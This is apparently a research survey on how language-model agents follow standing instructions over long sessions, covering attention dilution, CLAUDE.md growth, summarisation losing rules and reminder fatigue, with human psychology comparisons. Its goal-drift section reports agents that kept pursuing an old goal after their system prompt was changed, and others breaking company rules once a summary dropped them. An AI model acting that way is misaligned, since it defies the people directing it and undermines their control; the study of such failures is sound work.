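Mittal also reports that formatting rules make models worse at the added task. The largest drop was in o4-mini's arithmetic accuracy, from 93% on one problem without a rule to 27% on a chain of three problems with a rule. Mittal gives no score for three problems without a rule, so the rule's effect is unknown. The number of problems is not an obvious explanation either, because o4-mini scored 54% on chains of five.

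The drop in accuracy is much smaller when one problem is compared with one problem. Accuracy fell from 93.3% to 85.9% for o4-mini, from 87.8% to 84.4% for DeepSeek and from 94.4% to 83.3% for Llama. On multiple-choice questions the three models lost between 6 and 10 points, and on trivia questions their scores barely changed. A drop in reasoning but not in simple recall would fit the idea that the rule and the task compete for some shared resource.

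The scoring could account for part of the drop. If the answer to a multiple-choice question does not use a standard phrase, the checker takes the first capital letter from A to D. In an answer written entirely in capitals, that might be the C of "CORRECT". Twelve of the 90 prompts had rules about capital or lower-case letters, enough to produce a drop of several points. For arithmetic, the checker takes the last number in the answer, which may not be the solution if a rule requires extra text at the end.

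Even if the added instruction does make models perform worse, the effect would differ from the human one. Psychologists measure how much people slow down on items that don't call for the remembered action, while most of Mittal's rules apply throughout the answer. A model that has to explain its arithmetic without commas is already carrying out the instruction, and the restriction may make the explanation harder to write. For a closer comparison, researchers could give the coding agent the rule about running tests after every edit, then check whether the rule makes it less accurate at reading files and diagnosing the bug before its first edit.

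The best-supported similarity to humans is therefore that models follow an instruction less often when they have more to do, although the size of this effect is uncertain. Mittal's results also show a modest loss of accuracy, which may or may not come from having to remember the instruction. They don't establish that models are especially likely to forget actions due at the end, or that a reminder restores compliance.

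### Many plans and many rules

Making several plans at once can remove the benefit of planning. In one study from Dalton and Spiller's *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2012), described in a press release from University of Chicago Press Journals, participants had either one or six activities to complete over five days, and half of them made specific plans. Planning helped people with a single goal but typically not people with several. Dalton and Spiller argue that planning for many goals draws attention to how hard it will be to achieve them all, which weakens commitment. When they presented the goals as manageable, planning helped again.

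Models also do worse with more rules, but some of this is arithmetic. If a model follows each rule with probability p, independently of the others, it follows all N of them with probability

pᴺ.

A model that follows each rule 90% of the time will follow five together only 59% of the time, even if the rules don't interfere with each other. Mittal's results show a somewhat larger drop for some models than this effect alone would produce. With no arithmetic to do, o4-mini followed every rule in 97% of answers when given three rules, but in only 55% when given five. This implies that its compliance with each rule fell from about 99% to 89%. DeepSeek showed a similar decline, while Llama still followed all five rules 95% of the time.

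Some rules are also hard to combine. Prompts that set both a word count and a number of bullet points scored 15 to 22 points below the average for prompts with two rules. These results can all be explained without the loss of commitment that Dalton and Spiller propose for people.

Coding agents often have far more than five standing instructions. Developers keep them in files such as CLAUDE.md, which the agent reads when it works on a project. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) tracked 247,694 instructions in 1,867 software projects. The average number of instructions in a file more than tripled over its lifetime, and the median file ended with 39. If all 39 applied to a task and an agent followed each one 99% of the time, it would follow them all in only 68% of tasks. But many standing instructions apply only occasionally, so an agent must also recognise which ones are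 relevant.

Chakrabarti argues that instruction files grow because developers forget why they added each instruction. Adding a line is easy, but deleting one might bring back a problem that nobody remembers. Removing one line at a time to test it isn't enough, because if two lines do the same job, each may look unnecessary while the other is there. Testing every combination of 39 instructions would take about 550 billion trials.

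The deletion records fit this explanation. The older an instruction was, the less likely developers were to delete it, and Chakrabarti estimates that they never individually delete about three-quarters of instructions. Two-thirds of the instructions that disappeared were lost in wholesale rewrites, and the files then grew faster than before. An outdated instruction can therefore stay in the agent's context for a long time.

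These records measure the size of the files, not whether agents follow them. Chakrabarti relies mainly on earlier studies for the claim that longer files make agents less obedient. In one of Chakrabarti's own experiments, a model repeatedly revised a prompt to meet hidden requirements. The prompt grew to about three times the necessary size without notes on why the model had added each instruction, but stayed close to the minimum with them. The model carrying out the task never saw these notes. Both versions met 44% of the requirements, so the extra instructions did no measurable harm. However, that kind of test needs only about two instructions, and three times as many is still far fewer than 39. When Chakrabarti used the same kind of notes to prune instruction files from real projects, agents followed instructions 17.7% better, but the test was small.

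## How the effect fades with delay, turns and context length

An agent may follow an instruction at first and ignore it later. Researchers often call this decay, but the word doesn't distinguish between the passage of time, the buildup of new text after the instruction, and software deleting the instruction to save space. Time and intervening activity are hard to separate in people, who keep thinking and acting as time passes, but they are completely separable in a model. If a user returns to a conversation after a week, the model reads the same text it would have read after a minute. It is just as likely to follow the instruction, unless someone has changed the model or its software in the meantime.

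### How long an if-then plan lasts

Papies, Aarts and de Vries (2009), in *Planning is for doing*, asked 59 students to leave a laboratory by an unusual route, turning right towards the cafeteria instead of left. One group wrote down a cue and what they would do when it came. A second group watched a screen that showed "returning to the experimenter", "opening door" and "turning right" together 15 times, to link the cue to the action without any planning. A control group saw unrelated words. After 15 minutes of other tasks, a hidden camera recorded which way each student turned. The first two groups turned right more often than the control group.

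A week later, 41 of the students came back. The researchers asked them again to go past the cafeteria, but gave them no new planning or learning task. This time only the planners did better than the control group. A link between cue and action may therefore explain the early benefit of a plan but not the lasting one. Papies and her colleagues suggest that planners imagine themselves acting, which stores the action more firmly in long-term memory, but they did not test this. The second test had about 14 students per group, so the result also needs repeating.

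The researchers restated the goal 15 minutes before the end of the second session, so the experiment shows that a plan can still help after a week, but not that students could remember the whole intention for that long.

Some benefits last longer. In a study by Holland, Aarts and Langendam (2006), cited by Papies and her colleagues, people who had planned to use the recycling bins in their offices were still doing so two months later. By then, using the bins may have become a habit that no longer depended on the plan. In the 642-test analysis, rehearsed plans had larger effects on average, but that does not show that their effects last longer. Later reminders can also help, although those in the word-puzzle experiments came only minutes before the target.

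### A toy example of dilution

For a model, the simplest explanation of fading is that an instruction gets a smaller share of attention as other text accumulates. Suppose an instruction has n tokens in a context of N tokens, and each of them gets r times the weight of an ordinary token. The instruction's share of attention is

nr / (nr + N − n).

Take an instruction of 50 tokens, each with 7.4 times the ordinary weight.

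| Context | Share of attention |
|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 28% |
| 10,000 tokens | 3.6% |
| 50,000 tokens | 0.7% |
| 50,000 tokens, including a fresh copy with 54.6 times the ordinary weight | About 5% for the copy |

The reminder looks powerful here mainly because the example assumes the model gives recent text much more weight. If the fresh copy had the same weight as the original, the two together would get only 1.5% of the total weight.

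A stronger match with the instruction could also offset dilution. Attention weights grow exponentially with the match score, so a score 2 points above that of ordinary text multiplies the weight by e², or about 7.4. Keeping a 28% share in 50,000 tokens would require a score about 6 points above that of ordinary text. Training could produce this difference for instructions that matter.

The example leaves out the model's other attention operations, some of which may specialise in finding instructions. It also ignores any influence the reminder has through the model's earlier output, and treats all other text as equally distracting. A 0.7% share of attention might be enough if nothing else in the context is relevant to the decision.

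### What remains of a prompt

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, had two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B talk to each other under different system prompts, such as "Always reply in French". Within eight rounds, the chatbots followed their own prompts less and had begun to adopt each other's. The researchers also tracked one attention operation in a smaller model, LLaMA2-7B, over 12 conversations. The operation's attention to the system prompt stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply between turns. This pattern differs from the effect of dilution alone, which would produce a smooth decline with every token, whoever wrote it.

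*Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers* (2026) similarly uses the average attention to the prompt in a model's last layer as one sign that instruction-following is failing. But attention weights can be misleading, partly because trained models often put a lot of weight on the first token even though it carries little information.

Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, avoids this problem by measuring the model's internal state directly. Xiang gives a model two different prompts followed by identical text. Any difference that remains between the two internal states must come from the prompts. After t tokens, this difference is roughly proportional to

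t^(−α),

with α between about 0.55 and 0.7 in most layers of trained models. If α is 0.6, ten times as much text leaves about a quarter of the difference. Simple dilution, where α is 1, would leave a tenth. Two unrelated sentences faded at about the same rate as two sentences that differed by one word. These models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and Xiang followed them for about 2,000 tokens, so the rate may be different in large models with long contexts.

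Xiang also had models continue their own text, then tested whether a simple classifier could identify the original prompt from the output. After 512 tokens, the classifier could no longer detect small differences in content or phrasing, but it could still identify the prompt's language more than 80% of the time. When a model starts in French, the French it has already written stays in its context and makes more French likely, so its output partly serves as a reminder.

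Increasing attention to an instruction can also change behaviour. When Xiang raised the attention scores for "answer only in French" in a model with half a billion parameters, the share of long answers written entirely in French rose from 31% to 94%. In a larger model, the boost had the side effect of making many answers discuss the instruction itself.

### Rules that fade and rules that last

Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, tested 12 models on a simulated debugging job. At turn 2, the model read a file containing eight formatting rules, three requirements and five prohibitions. Between turns 5 and 25, it had to write a detailed incident report. The table shows how often Mistral Large 3 followed four of the rules, with 30 runs for each row.

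| Turn of the report | Include the incident number | No bullet points | No code blocks | Never write "however" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 73% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 100% | 53% | 93% | 90% |
| 13 | 100% | 37% | 73% | 97% |
| 16 | 100% | 33% | 77% | 97% |
| 20 | 100% | 27% | 80% | 93% |
| 25 | 100% | 20% | 53% | 100% |

Gamage concludes that models follow prohibitions less as a conversation goes on but keep following requirements. Most of this pattern comes from the ban on bullet points, and compliance with some other prohibitions hardly fell. Bullet points suit a detailed incident report, so the rules that fade may be those that go against what the model would normally do. Some requirements weren't followed reliably either. Qwen 3.5 left out a required closing tag in more than half of its reports, even at turn 5. Gemma 4 31B followed almost every rule at every turn.

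The model may have kept including the incident number because it had already written it in every reply and could copy it. When the model follows a rule against bullet points, it leaves nothing to copy, and any bullet point it uses by mistake becomes an example of breaking the rule. Gamage accepts that the experiment cannot distinguish this explanation from a loss of attention.

The number of tokens in the context predicted failures, but the number of turns did not. The effect of added text also depended on its content. Adding about 10,000 tokens of descriptions of cloud-computing tools increased failures in many of the models. Gamage gave two of these models neutral descriptions of similar length instead, which produced 38% of the increase in Gemini 2.5 Flash and none of it in Llama 3.3 70B. TriggerBench also found that models gave fewer reminders as dialogues grew longer.

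Gamage recommends repeating prohibitions before compliance drops below half, which would mean at least every seven turns for Qwen 3.5 and every ten for Mistral Large 3.

### Does drift settle at a level that reminders can lower?

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift levels off and that reminders lower the level. They compare a model's predictions with those of GPT-4.1, which reads the same conversation and serves as the standard for staying on the goal. If the tested model gives each possible next token y a probability q(y), and GPT-4.1 gives it p(y), the divergence is

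D = Σ q(y) ln[q(y) / p(y)].

This is zero when the two models make identical predictions. A large value can mean that a model has lost its goal or that it words things differently.

In one experiment, models played customers with fixed goals in τ-bench, a benchmark of shopping and airline conversations. The researchers restated the customer's goal at turns 4 and 7. Another model, OpenAI's o1, rated from 1 to 5 how well each reply fitted the customer's goal and character. The table gives the average ratings over all turns.

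| Model | Divergence without reminders | Divergence with reminders | Judge's score without reminders | Judge's score with reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.8 | 5.4 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2 7B | 6.8 | 6.4 | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.9 | 6.1 | 2.7 | 3.4 |

Divergence usually fell right after a reminder, but the model sometimes began to drift again. The judge's scores improved more clearly than divergence did.

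The evidence for a stable level is weaker. Dongre and colleagues fit a straight line to the changes from one turn to the next,

Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ = a + bDₜ,

and estimate the equilibrium as −a/b, the point where the expected change is zero. They interpret a negative b as a restoring force that pulls the model back when it drifts too far. For Llama 3.1 8B, the estimated equilibrium fell from 20.4 without reminders to 17.6 with them. For Llama 3.1 70B, it rose from 14.8 to 15.7.

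These estimates are much higher than the τ-bench averages. They seem to come from a second experiment, in which models rewrote a passage for eight turns under fixed rules while the user pushed for a more informal style.

A negative slope does not require a restoring force. Suppose divergence has a constant average and each turn adds independent random noise. After an unusually high value, the next one will probably be closer to average, simply because the high value was a fluke. If Dₜ = μ + eₜ, where μ is the average and eₜ is the noise, the change is eₜ₊₁ − eₜ. The slope of that change against Dₜ is then

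−Var(eₜ) / Var(eₜ) = −1.

With pure noise, the line should also explain about half of the variation in the changes. For Llama 3.1 70B without reminders, the fitted slope was −1.049 and the line explained 49% of the variation, almost exactly what noise would produce. With reminders, the slope was −1.007. A gradual pull back towards the equilibrium would give a slope between 0 and −1.

The equilibrium of 17.6 for Llama 3.1 8B has a further problem, because it comes from a slope of −2.444. Under that equation, the model would swing around 17.6 by growing amounts and never settle there. If it started 2 points above the equilibrium, it would next be about 2.9 points below it, then 4.2 above.

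The slope is very uncertain. The published rank correlations are all values that seven data points can produce, so each line seems to be fitted to the seven changes between eight turns. With so few points, the standard error of the −2.444 slope is about 1, too large to distinguish it reliably from −1. Divergence did not grow out of control in these runs, but eight turns are weak evidence about an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls.

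### Copying earlier behaviour

An agent's own history can make it drift from a goal even when context length does little harm. In *Technical Report* (2025), Arike, Donoway and colleagues put agents in charge of a simulated investment fund. In the hardest version, an agent had to pursue profit temporarily, then return to its main goal of reducing carbon emissions while messages urged it to keep pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to the main goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a profit phase of only 16 steps. Agents were more likely to keep shares they should have sold than to buy the wrong ones.

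To test the effect of length, the researchers replaced the whole profit phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Most agents then drifted much less. This is evidence against simple dilution by a longer context, although a meaningless repeated token may attract less attention than ordinary text.

Arike and colleagues then restored the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies and tool results with random strings. The more random strings the agent had seen, the worse it did afterwards, as if it were continuing the pattern. Agents that had drifted more in the original experiment also tended to do worse here, but most of these correlations were not statistically significant, and they call the result suggestive.

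Stronger wording at the start, which added "Remember: your one and only goal" and told the agent to ignore the competing aim, greatly reduced drift when the agent only had to resist pressure. It was not enough when the agent had to change what it was already doing.

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with models including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under pressure, GPT-4o mini still drifted from a goal of maximising profit, but the newer models showed almost no drift over 30 steps. When the newer models took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued its behaviour, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to the original goal.

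In another test, Menon and colleagues edited the system prompt after 15 steps to give the agent the opposite goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal. The 15 steps of earlier behaviour outweighed the new instruction. The version of Claude that reasoned before acting usually switched. Each experiment had only ten runs and the models date from 2025, so the results show that the problem exists but not how common it is in the latest systems.

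Long runs can also fail without a steady decline. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents, describes Vending-Bench, in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business in runs that can reach 20 million tokens or more. Capable models make a profit in most runs, but every model has some runs in which it falls into a loop of failures and rarely recovers. These breakdowns are not clearly related to the context filling up.

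Models can also perform worse in short conversations. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split complete requests into pieces and revealed them one turn at a time. Average performance across 15 models fell from 90% to 65%, and it fell even in two-turn conversations. The models guessed at missing details, gave full answers too early and then kept relying on those answers when new information arrived.

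Laban and Hayashi define two ways of restating the earlier turns. In "recap", the user repeats all the details of the request in one final message. In "snowball", each message repeats everything the user has revealed so far. Both spare the model from gathering details across messages, but neither removes its earlier wrong answers from the context. If a model keeps building on those answers, starting a new conversation with the complete request should work better than a reminder.

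### When software deletes the instruction

All of these instructions were still in the context. But when software summarises a long conversation, an instruction can disappear, as Saha's ten facts did. To measure the effect of this loss, Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave seven models rules such as never emailing anyone outside the company, had them work on other tasks, and then gave them a request that broke the rule.

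With the full conversation in context, no model broke a rule. After one round of summarising, the models broke the rules in 30% of runs. Models that had never seen a rule did the forbidden thing in 47% of runs. For five of the models, Chen checked whether each summary had kept the rule. These models broke the rule in none of the 90 runs where the summary had kept it and in 38% of the 315 runs where it had not.

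To separate the effect of deleting a rule from the effect of context length, Chen tested one model, GLM-5.1, on a conversation of 5,900 tokens. With the full conversation, the model never broke the rule. With a summary that left the rule out, it broke the rule 60% of the time, and when the rule was put back into the same summary, it never did. Deletion alone was enough to cause the failure, at least in a fairly short context.

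How often a model breaks rules also depends on which model writes the summary. GLM-5.1 broke 7% of company-specific rules with its own summaries and 53% with summaries written by DeepSeek-V4. Shorter summaries are also more likely to leave out the rule. As Chen cut the limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%.

Software can prevent this by copying the rule back after every summary, which took about 47 tokens and eliminated violations in Chen's main tests. Restoring a lost rule differs from reminding people who still know what to do but forget to do it, like most students in the F10 experiment. Placing the rule in a system message that the software never summarises also worked. In a test on three models, summarising then caused no extra violations, but it raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points when the rule was in an ordinary user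 message.

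## Repeated reminders and reminder fatigue

If developers follow Gamage's advice and repeat prohibitions every seven or ten turns, an agent in a long session will read the same message dozens of times. People often stop responding to messages repeated this frequently. Testing whether models do the same is hard, because late reminders differ from early ones in other ways besides being repeats.

### What counts as fatigue

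Reminder fatigue is only the part of a decline in compliance that earlier reminders caused. A coding agent that follows its first reminder to run the tests may ignore its tenth for other reasons. The context may have grown longer, the reminder may matter less (for example, if the agent has only changed a comment since the last test run), or the agent may be struggling with a harder bug.

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, offer a definition that isolates this part. They study people who receive repeated advice from software, such as doctors who see alerts about their patients. Their "habituation effect" compares two situations at the same moment, t:

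Δₜ = Yₜ(advice every time up to t) − Yₜ(advice for the first time at t),

where Y is the average outcome. Doctors gain experience and their patients change over the months, but these changes affect both terms equally and cancel out. A negative Δ means that the earlier advice made the latest advice less useful. This can happen because people ignore the advice or because they trust it too much, so a test of reminder fatigue should measure whether people do what the reminder asks.

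Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of software that helps people make decisions, and only 51 of them dealt with changes in behaviour over repeated exposure.

Repetition can also have the opposite effect. *Investigation the role of contrast on habituation and sensitisation effects* describes sensitisation, in which people respond more strongly to something after their first few encounters with it.

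### Clinicians who override reminders

Medical software reminds clinicians about vaccines and screening tests, and warns them when drugs may interact. Clinicians dismiss most of these messages, and many people blame "alert fatigue". *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) points out that this term covers two explanations. One is overload, in which clinicians get too many messages to sort the useful from the useless. The other is desensitisation, in which a message loses its effect as people get used to it.

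They tested both explanations with the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, who received nearly 1.3 million care reminders over three and a half years. The typical clinician accepted 19% of them. The acceptance rate was 30% lower for each extra reminder per visit (for example, 14% instead of 20%). It was also 10% lower for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that the clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. The number of patients or visits made no clear difference.

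Ancker and colleagues followed six newly introduced reminders month by month to look for desensitisation. Acceptance peaked early and then declined for only one, a flu vaccination reminder for patients over 65. Clinicians probably accepted it less often later in the season because more patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere, not because of fatigue.

The clearest result is therefore about the number of reminders that arrive together, which is closer to an effect of heavy load than to fatigue in the strict sense. Even this result comes from comparing clinicians who may have had different kinds of patients. For example, clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more care reminders, which overload would not explain.

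The figures for repeats are also ambiguous. Clinicians dismissed 88% of a reminder's repeats when they had dismissed it the first time, compared with 52% when they had accepted it. They may have formed a habit of dismissing the reminder, or their original reason for dismissing it may still have applied. For example, a patient who refused a vaccine in March may still refuse it in June.

Other evidence does show response rates declining over time. Ancker and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which doctors' response rate to alerts asking them to recruit patients for a clinical study fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. The timing of an alert also matters. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, an interview study, hospital staff described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it to do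 something else.

### Getting used to warnings

Research on computer security warnings gives better evidence that repetition itself weakens a response. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues found that activity in the brain's visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and fell further with more exposures. But less brain activity does not necessarily mean less caution, since someone may recognise a warning at a glance and still obey it.

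A later field experiment measured people's behavior over three weeks. Each weekday, 102 students chose and reviewed three phone apps from an online store, where they saw about five permission warnings a day. The researchers had told them to reject any app that asked for one of four risky permissions, such as permission to delete their photos. Some students always saw the same warning design, while others saw designs that kept changing.

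| Design of the warning | Risky apps rejected at the start | Risky apps rejected after three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 87% | 55% |
| Changing | 87% | 76% |

Both groups had the same task over the same period, and the permissions were equally risky throughout, so the 21-point gap at the end is good evidence that seeing the same design repeatedly made students less careful. The smaller decline in the other group could have other causes, such as boredom or learning that nothing bad happened after installing a risky app. Students rejected more risky apps after a break of a day or more, which is typical of habituation.

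### How often to remind people

If repetition causes fatigue, less frequent reminders might work better. In a trial in Kenya, Pop-Eleches and colleagues sent text messages to adults who had recently started taking HIV medication. According to *mHealth in Sub-Saharan Africa*, 53% of patients who received weekly texts took at least 90% of their doses over 48 weeks, compared with 40% of those who received none. *Interventions to improve antiretroviral therapy adherence among adolescents* reports that daily texts had no detectable benefit. The shorter texts read only "This is your reminder" and did not mention the medicine or when to take it.

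The trial gives only one figure for each group over its whole length, so it cannot show whether daily texts worked at first and then lost their effect, as they would if fatigue explained the result. Patients may have found daily texts annoying from the start. Other trials also had different results. *A systematic review and meta-analysis in the effectiveness of mobile phone interventions* describes another trial in which weekly texts did not show the same benefit, and reports that daily texts improved adherence in two of three trials.

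*The feasibility, acceptability, and preliminary impact of real-time monitors and SMS* describes a small Ugandan trial of tuberculosis treatment in which the typical patient took 96.1% of doses with daily texts, 92.5% with weekly texts and 92.2% with none. The differences were not statistically significant. Each group's adherence was similar in both phases of the six-month study, so there was no sign of fatigue.

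Sending messages more often can make each one harder to remember. In *Public health communications and alert fatigue* (2013), Baseman and colleagues sent public health messages to health workers at different rates. Each extra message per week reduced the odds of remembering a message's content by 41%. If 60% of people would otherwise remember it, one extra message a week would reduce that to about 47%. However, the health workers may simply have mixed up the messages in memory, which can happen even if people read each one attentively.

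Outside medicine, the clearest sign that people respond less to repeated reminders comes from prompts to exercise. *Advancing Understanding of Just-in-Time States for Supporting Physical Activity (Project JustWalk JITAI)* describes an earlier trial, HeartSteps, in which phone notifications encouraged people to walk. As the trial went on, the notifications had less effect on the number of steps people took in the next 30 minutes. The researchers suggest that people came to see the notifications as more of a burden than a help. But such notifications do not always have a clear effect in the first place. In *Impact of Push Notifications on Physical Activity and Sodium Intake*, a much larger trial with patients who had high blood pressure, activity notifications had no significant effect on steps in the following hour.

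### A simulated week with periodic reminders

PM-Bench is the most direct test so far of how often to remind a model. Liu and Gabriel adapted it from Virtual Week, a board game that psychologists use to test prospective memory. Players move through imaginary days and have to remember to run errands.

The simulated week has 80 steps, with 10 to 13 a day. At each step, the agent reads a short scene and chooses one of three ordinary activities, which serve as the ongoing task. It also sees a menu of other actions and must select any that are due. In one scene, the agent is making breakfast and can pour coffee, open a note or check the window. The menu includes taking an antibiotic at breakfast, finishing an intake form and cleaning a mug, but only the antibiotic is due.

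The menu mixes the week's 81 scored tasks with 74 decoys. Some tasks depend on a clock time and others on an event, and some are announced a day or more in advance. Eleven updates cancel, change or reschedule tasks. The agent cannot see the time unless it asks, and some cues appear only if it checks one of ten other sources, such as its email or an appointment website.

At each step, Liu and Gabriel compare the set of actions the agent selected with the set that was due. If three actions were due and the agent selected one of them plus a decoy, it would have one hit, one false alarm and two misses. They add up these counts over the week and calculate "set-F1", the measure proposed earlier for the testing rule. For that single step, it would be

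2 × 1 / (2 × 1 + 1 + 2) = 0.4.

Eight models went through the same week without reminders and with each of three reminder schedules. The reminders only encouraged the agent to check its sources of information and did not restate any tasks. The table combines all eight models' results. Its counts of tasks done on time are estimates from the published totals.

| Reminders | Average set-F1 | Tasks done on time, out of 648 | False alarms | Checks of the clock and other sources |
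|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.0% | 358 | 199 | 106 |
| Chosen by the agent | 65.1% | 398 | 178 | 130 |
| Every 60 minutes | 56.6% | 378 | 422 | 172 |
| Every 30 minutes | 57.8% | 394 | 489 | 203 |

The fixed schedules lowered the average score even though the models kept responding to reminders. With half-hourly reminders, they did about 36 more tasks on time than with no reminders, but also had 290 more false alarms. The models over-responded, whereas an agent with reminder fatigue would let reminders pass without acting.

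The models may have treated each reminder as a sign that something was due. They could have checked before acting, but even with half-hourly reminders they made only 203 checks in 640 steps. The system prompt may have contributed, because it allowed the agents to act when unsure.

These totals do not rule out fatigue. The models could have over-responded on the first day and ignored reminders by the last, and the change would not show in totals for the whole week. We can also learn little about the effect of reminder frequency from the two schedules. The simulated day runs from 7 a.m. to 10 p.m., so its steps are more than an hour apart on average, and a half-hourly schedule may not have produced many more reminders than an hourly one.

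Letting the agent choose gave the best average, but most of the improvement came from Qwen3-8B, the smallest of the eight models, which rose from 42.0% to 71.9%. The other seven gained 1.5 points on average, and three did worse. Each model went through the week only once in each condition, so some of these differences may be due to chance. The detailed results show that the 65.1% is the average for all eight models, although the abstract attributes it to an agent using GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 scored 79.1%.

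Reminders can reduce false alarms as well as increase them. In the later PM-Bench study, reminders from RWM, a separate agent that watches the main agent, reduced false alarms for all five models. Reminders that respond to what is happening may cause fewer mistakes than reminders on a fixed schedule, although the two studies used different models.

### A ledger with 400 entries

In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) tested what happens when software adds the same kind of text before every step of a long task. The model, Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode off, kept a ledger of 400 records. It received the rules once, then one record at a time, each with a four-character code, two numbers and a random string to copy.

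For each record, the model had to write how many records it had processed so far, the code in capitals, the sum of the two numbers and the copied string. If the code had appeared before, the model had to report a duplicate instead. The model's answers, including any mistakes, stayed in its context.

Serval scored each part of the answer separately. Without added text, the model never lost count in 20 runs, or 8,000 steps, but it became worse at recognising duplicates. It missed some repeats from 150 or more steps earlier, and it reported new codes as duplicates once in the first half of the runs and 39 times in the second. Serval had not repeated any instructions, so reminders did not cause this increase in false alarms.

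Serval then added different kinds of text before every record. The last column of the table gives the chance that a run with no earlier duplicate-recognition errors makes its first one at a given step.

| Text added before every record | Runs | Runs in which the model lost count | Chance of a first duplicate-recognition error per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0 | 0.4% |
| The rules | 8 | 6 | 14% |
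| A list of codes already seen | 20 | 20 | 0.2% |
| Irrelevant text | 20 | 20 | 0.5% |

When Serval repeated the rules, every run had a duplicate-recognition error within the first 25 steps. The extra length probably doesn't explain this, because the irrelevant text was longer than the rules and had a much smaller effect. The list of codes roughly halved the chance of a first error but made the model lose count in every run, so text that helps with one part of a task can harm another. Serval repeated the rules in only 12 runs, including four on a second machine, and treats the result as an observation rather than a formal test.

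In a follow-up, Serval tried to prevent the counting errors. With irrelevant text before each of 200 records, the model lost count in 15 of 20 runs. When an exact reminder, "last valid counter = N", also preceded each record, it did not lose count in any of the 20 runs. When neutral text of the same length replaced the reminder, the model lost count in 19 runs. The reminder therefore did more than add length or separate the irrelevant text from the record.

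This reminder made the task very easy, though, because software always supplied the correct number and the model only had to add one. The ledger also needed a new number at every step, whereas a reminder to run the tests repeats an instruction the agent already has.

A single reminder was less reliable. In the 15 runs where the model made a counting error, Serval gave it one exact reminder just after the first error. The model never recovered in five runs, recovered and stayed correct to the end in four, recovered but later lost count again in four, and recovered only briefly in one. The last run ended too soon to tell. Serval had predicted a relapse but considers the result inconclusive.

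One reminder was often not enough, which may be because the model's own earlier wrong answers worked against it. In another experiment, Serval changed the count in one of the model's earlier answers by ten, and all 20 runs continued from the wrong number. When a reminder of the correct number preceded every later record, all 20 were correct again within two steps. In the fund-management experiments, the agent's earlier trades similarly worked against the restated goals.

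None of these experiments could reveal fatigue. Serval's software added the text only to the current record and removed it before the next, so old reminders never accumulated in the model's context. The exact reminder's success over 200 steps therefore does not rule out fatigue. The harm from repeating the rules must have come from the current copy or from errors in the model's earlier answers.

People remember earlier reminders even when they can no longer see them. But if software deletes an old reminder and the model's response to it from the context, that reminder can't make the model less responsive to later ones.

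### Reminders in a working coding agent

There is little public information about reminders in products. Bui notes that most coding agents in commercial use are closed-source and that their designs are undocumented. The most detailed account is Bui's description of OpenDev and its triggered reminders.

OpenDev allows at most two reminders about unfinished items and three about recovering from an error. Some other reminders appear only once, such as the message that the user has approved the agent's plan. If the agent does not respond to the last allowed reminder, the software accepts its decision and continues.

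Bui gives two reasons for these limits. First, a reminder that appears after every step becomes "noise the model learns to ignore". Second, before OpenDev had limits, some reminders did appear after every step, and the agent got stuck in a loop of responding to them. Ignoring reminders looks like reminder fatigue, but responding to them over and over is the opposite failure and looks more like the PM-Bench agents' false alarms.

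Both claims come from engineering experience, and Bui gives no figures for either. The word "learns" is misleading, since the model itself does not change during a session. If OpenDev's agent starts to ignore a reminder, the cause could be the earlier copies of the reminder, the record of it ignoring them, or the growing length of the conversation.

Bui also reports that agents followed reminders more often when the software labelled them as messages from the user instead of system messages. Specific advice worked better than a general instruction to try again. For example, if an edit fails because a file has changed, OpenDev tells the agent to read the file again and retry. If agents ignore a reminder, developers may therefore be able to improve it by rewriting it, without sending it more often.

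### A test that would isolate fatigue

Some trials look for fatigue by comparing people who get reminders with people who do not, and checking whether the gap between them changes. The hospital trial *Effectiveness of a Hospital-Based Computerized Decision Support System* took this approach. It controls for changes that affect both groups, but Wang and Baiocchi show why it is not enough. Let τₜ be the effect at time t of having had reminders all along, compared with never having had them, and let δₜ be the effect of a first reminder at time t. Then

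τₜ − τ₁ = (δₜ − δ₁) + Δₜ.

The change in the gap is the change in how well a first reminder would work plus the habituation effect. For a model, a first reminder might work less well late in a session because the context is longer, and in a simple comparison, that drop would look like fatigue.

With people, researchers can separate the two by starting and stopping reminders at different times for different participants, as Wang and Baiocchi propose. They can also decide at random each day whether to send one. In *HabitWalk*, participants formed implementation intentions to walk and then had a 50% chance of receiving a prompt on each of the next 105 days. Because the prompts were random, researchers can compare prompts that followed several others with prompts that happened to follow a break.

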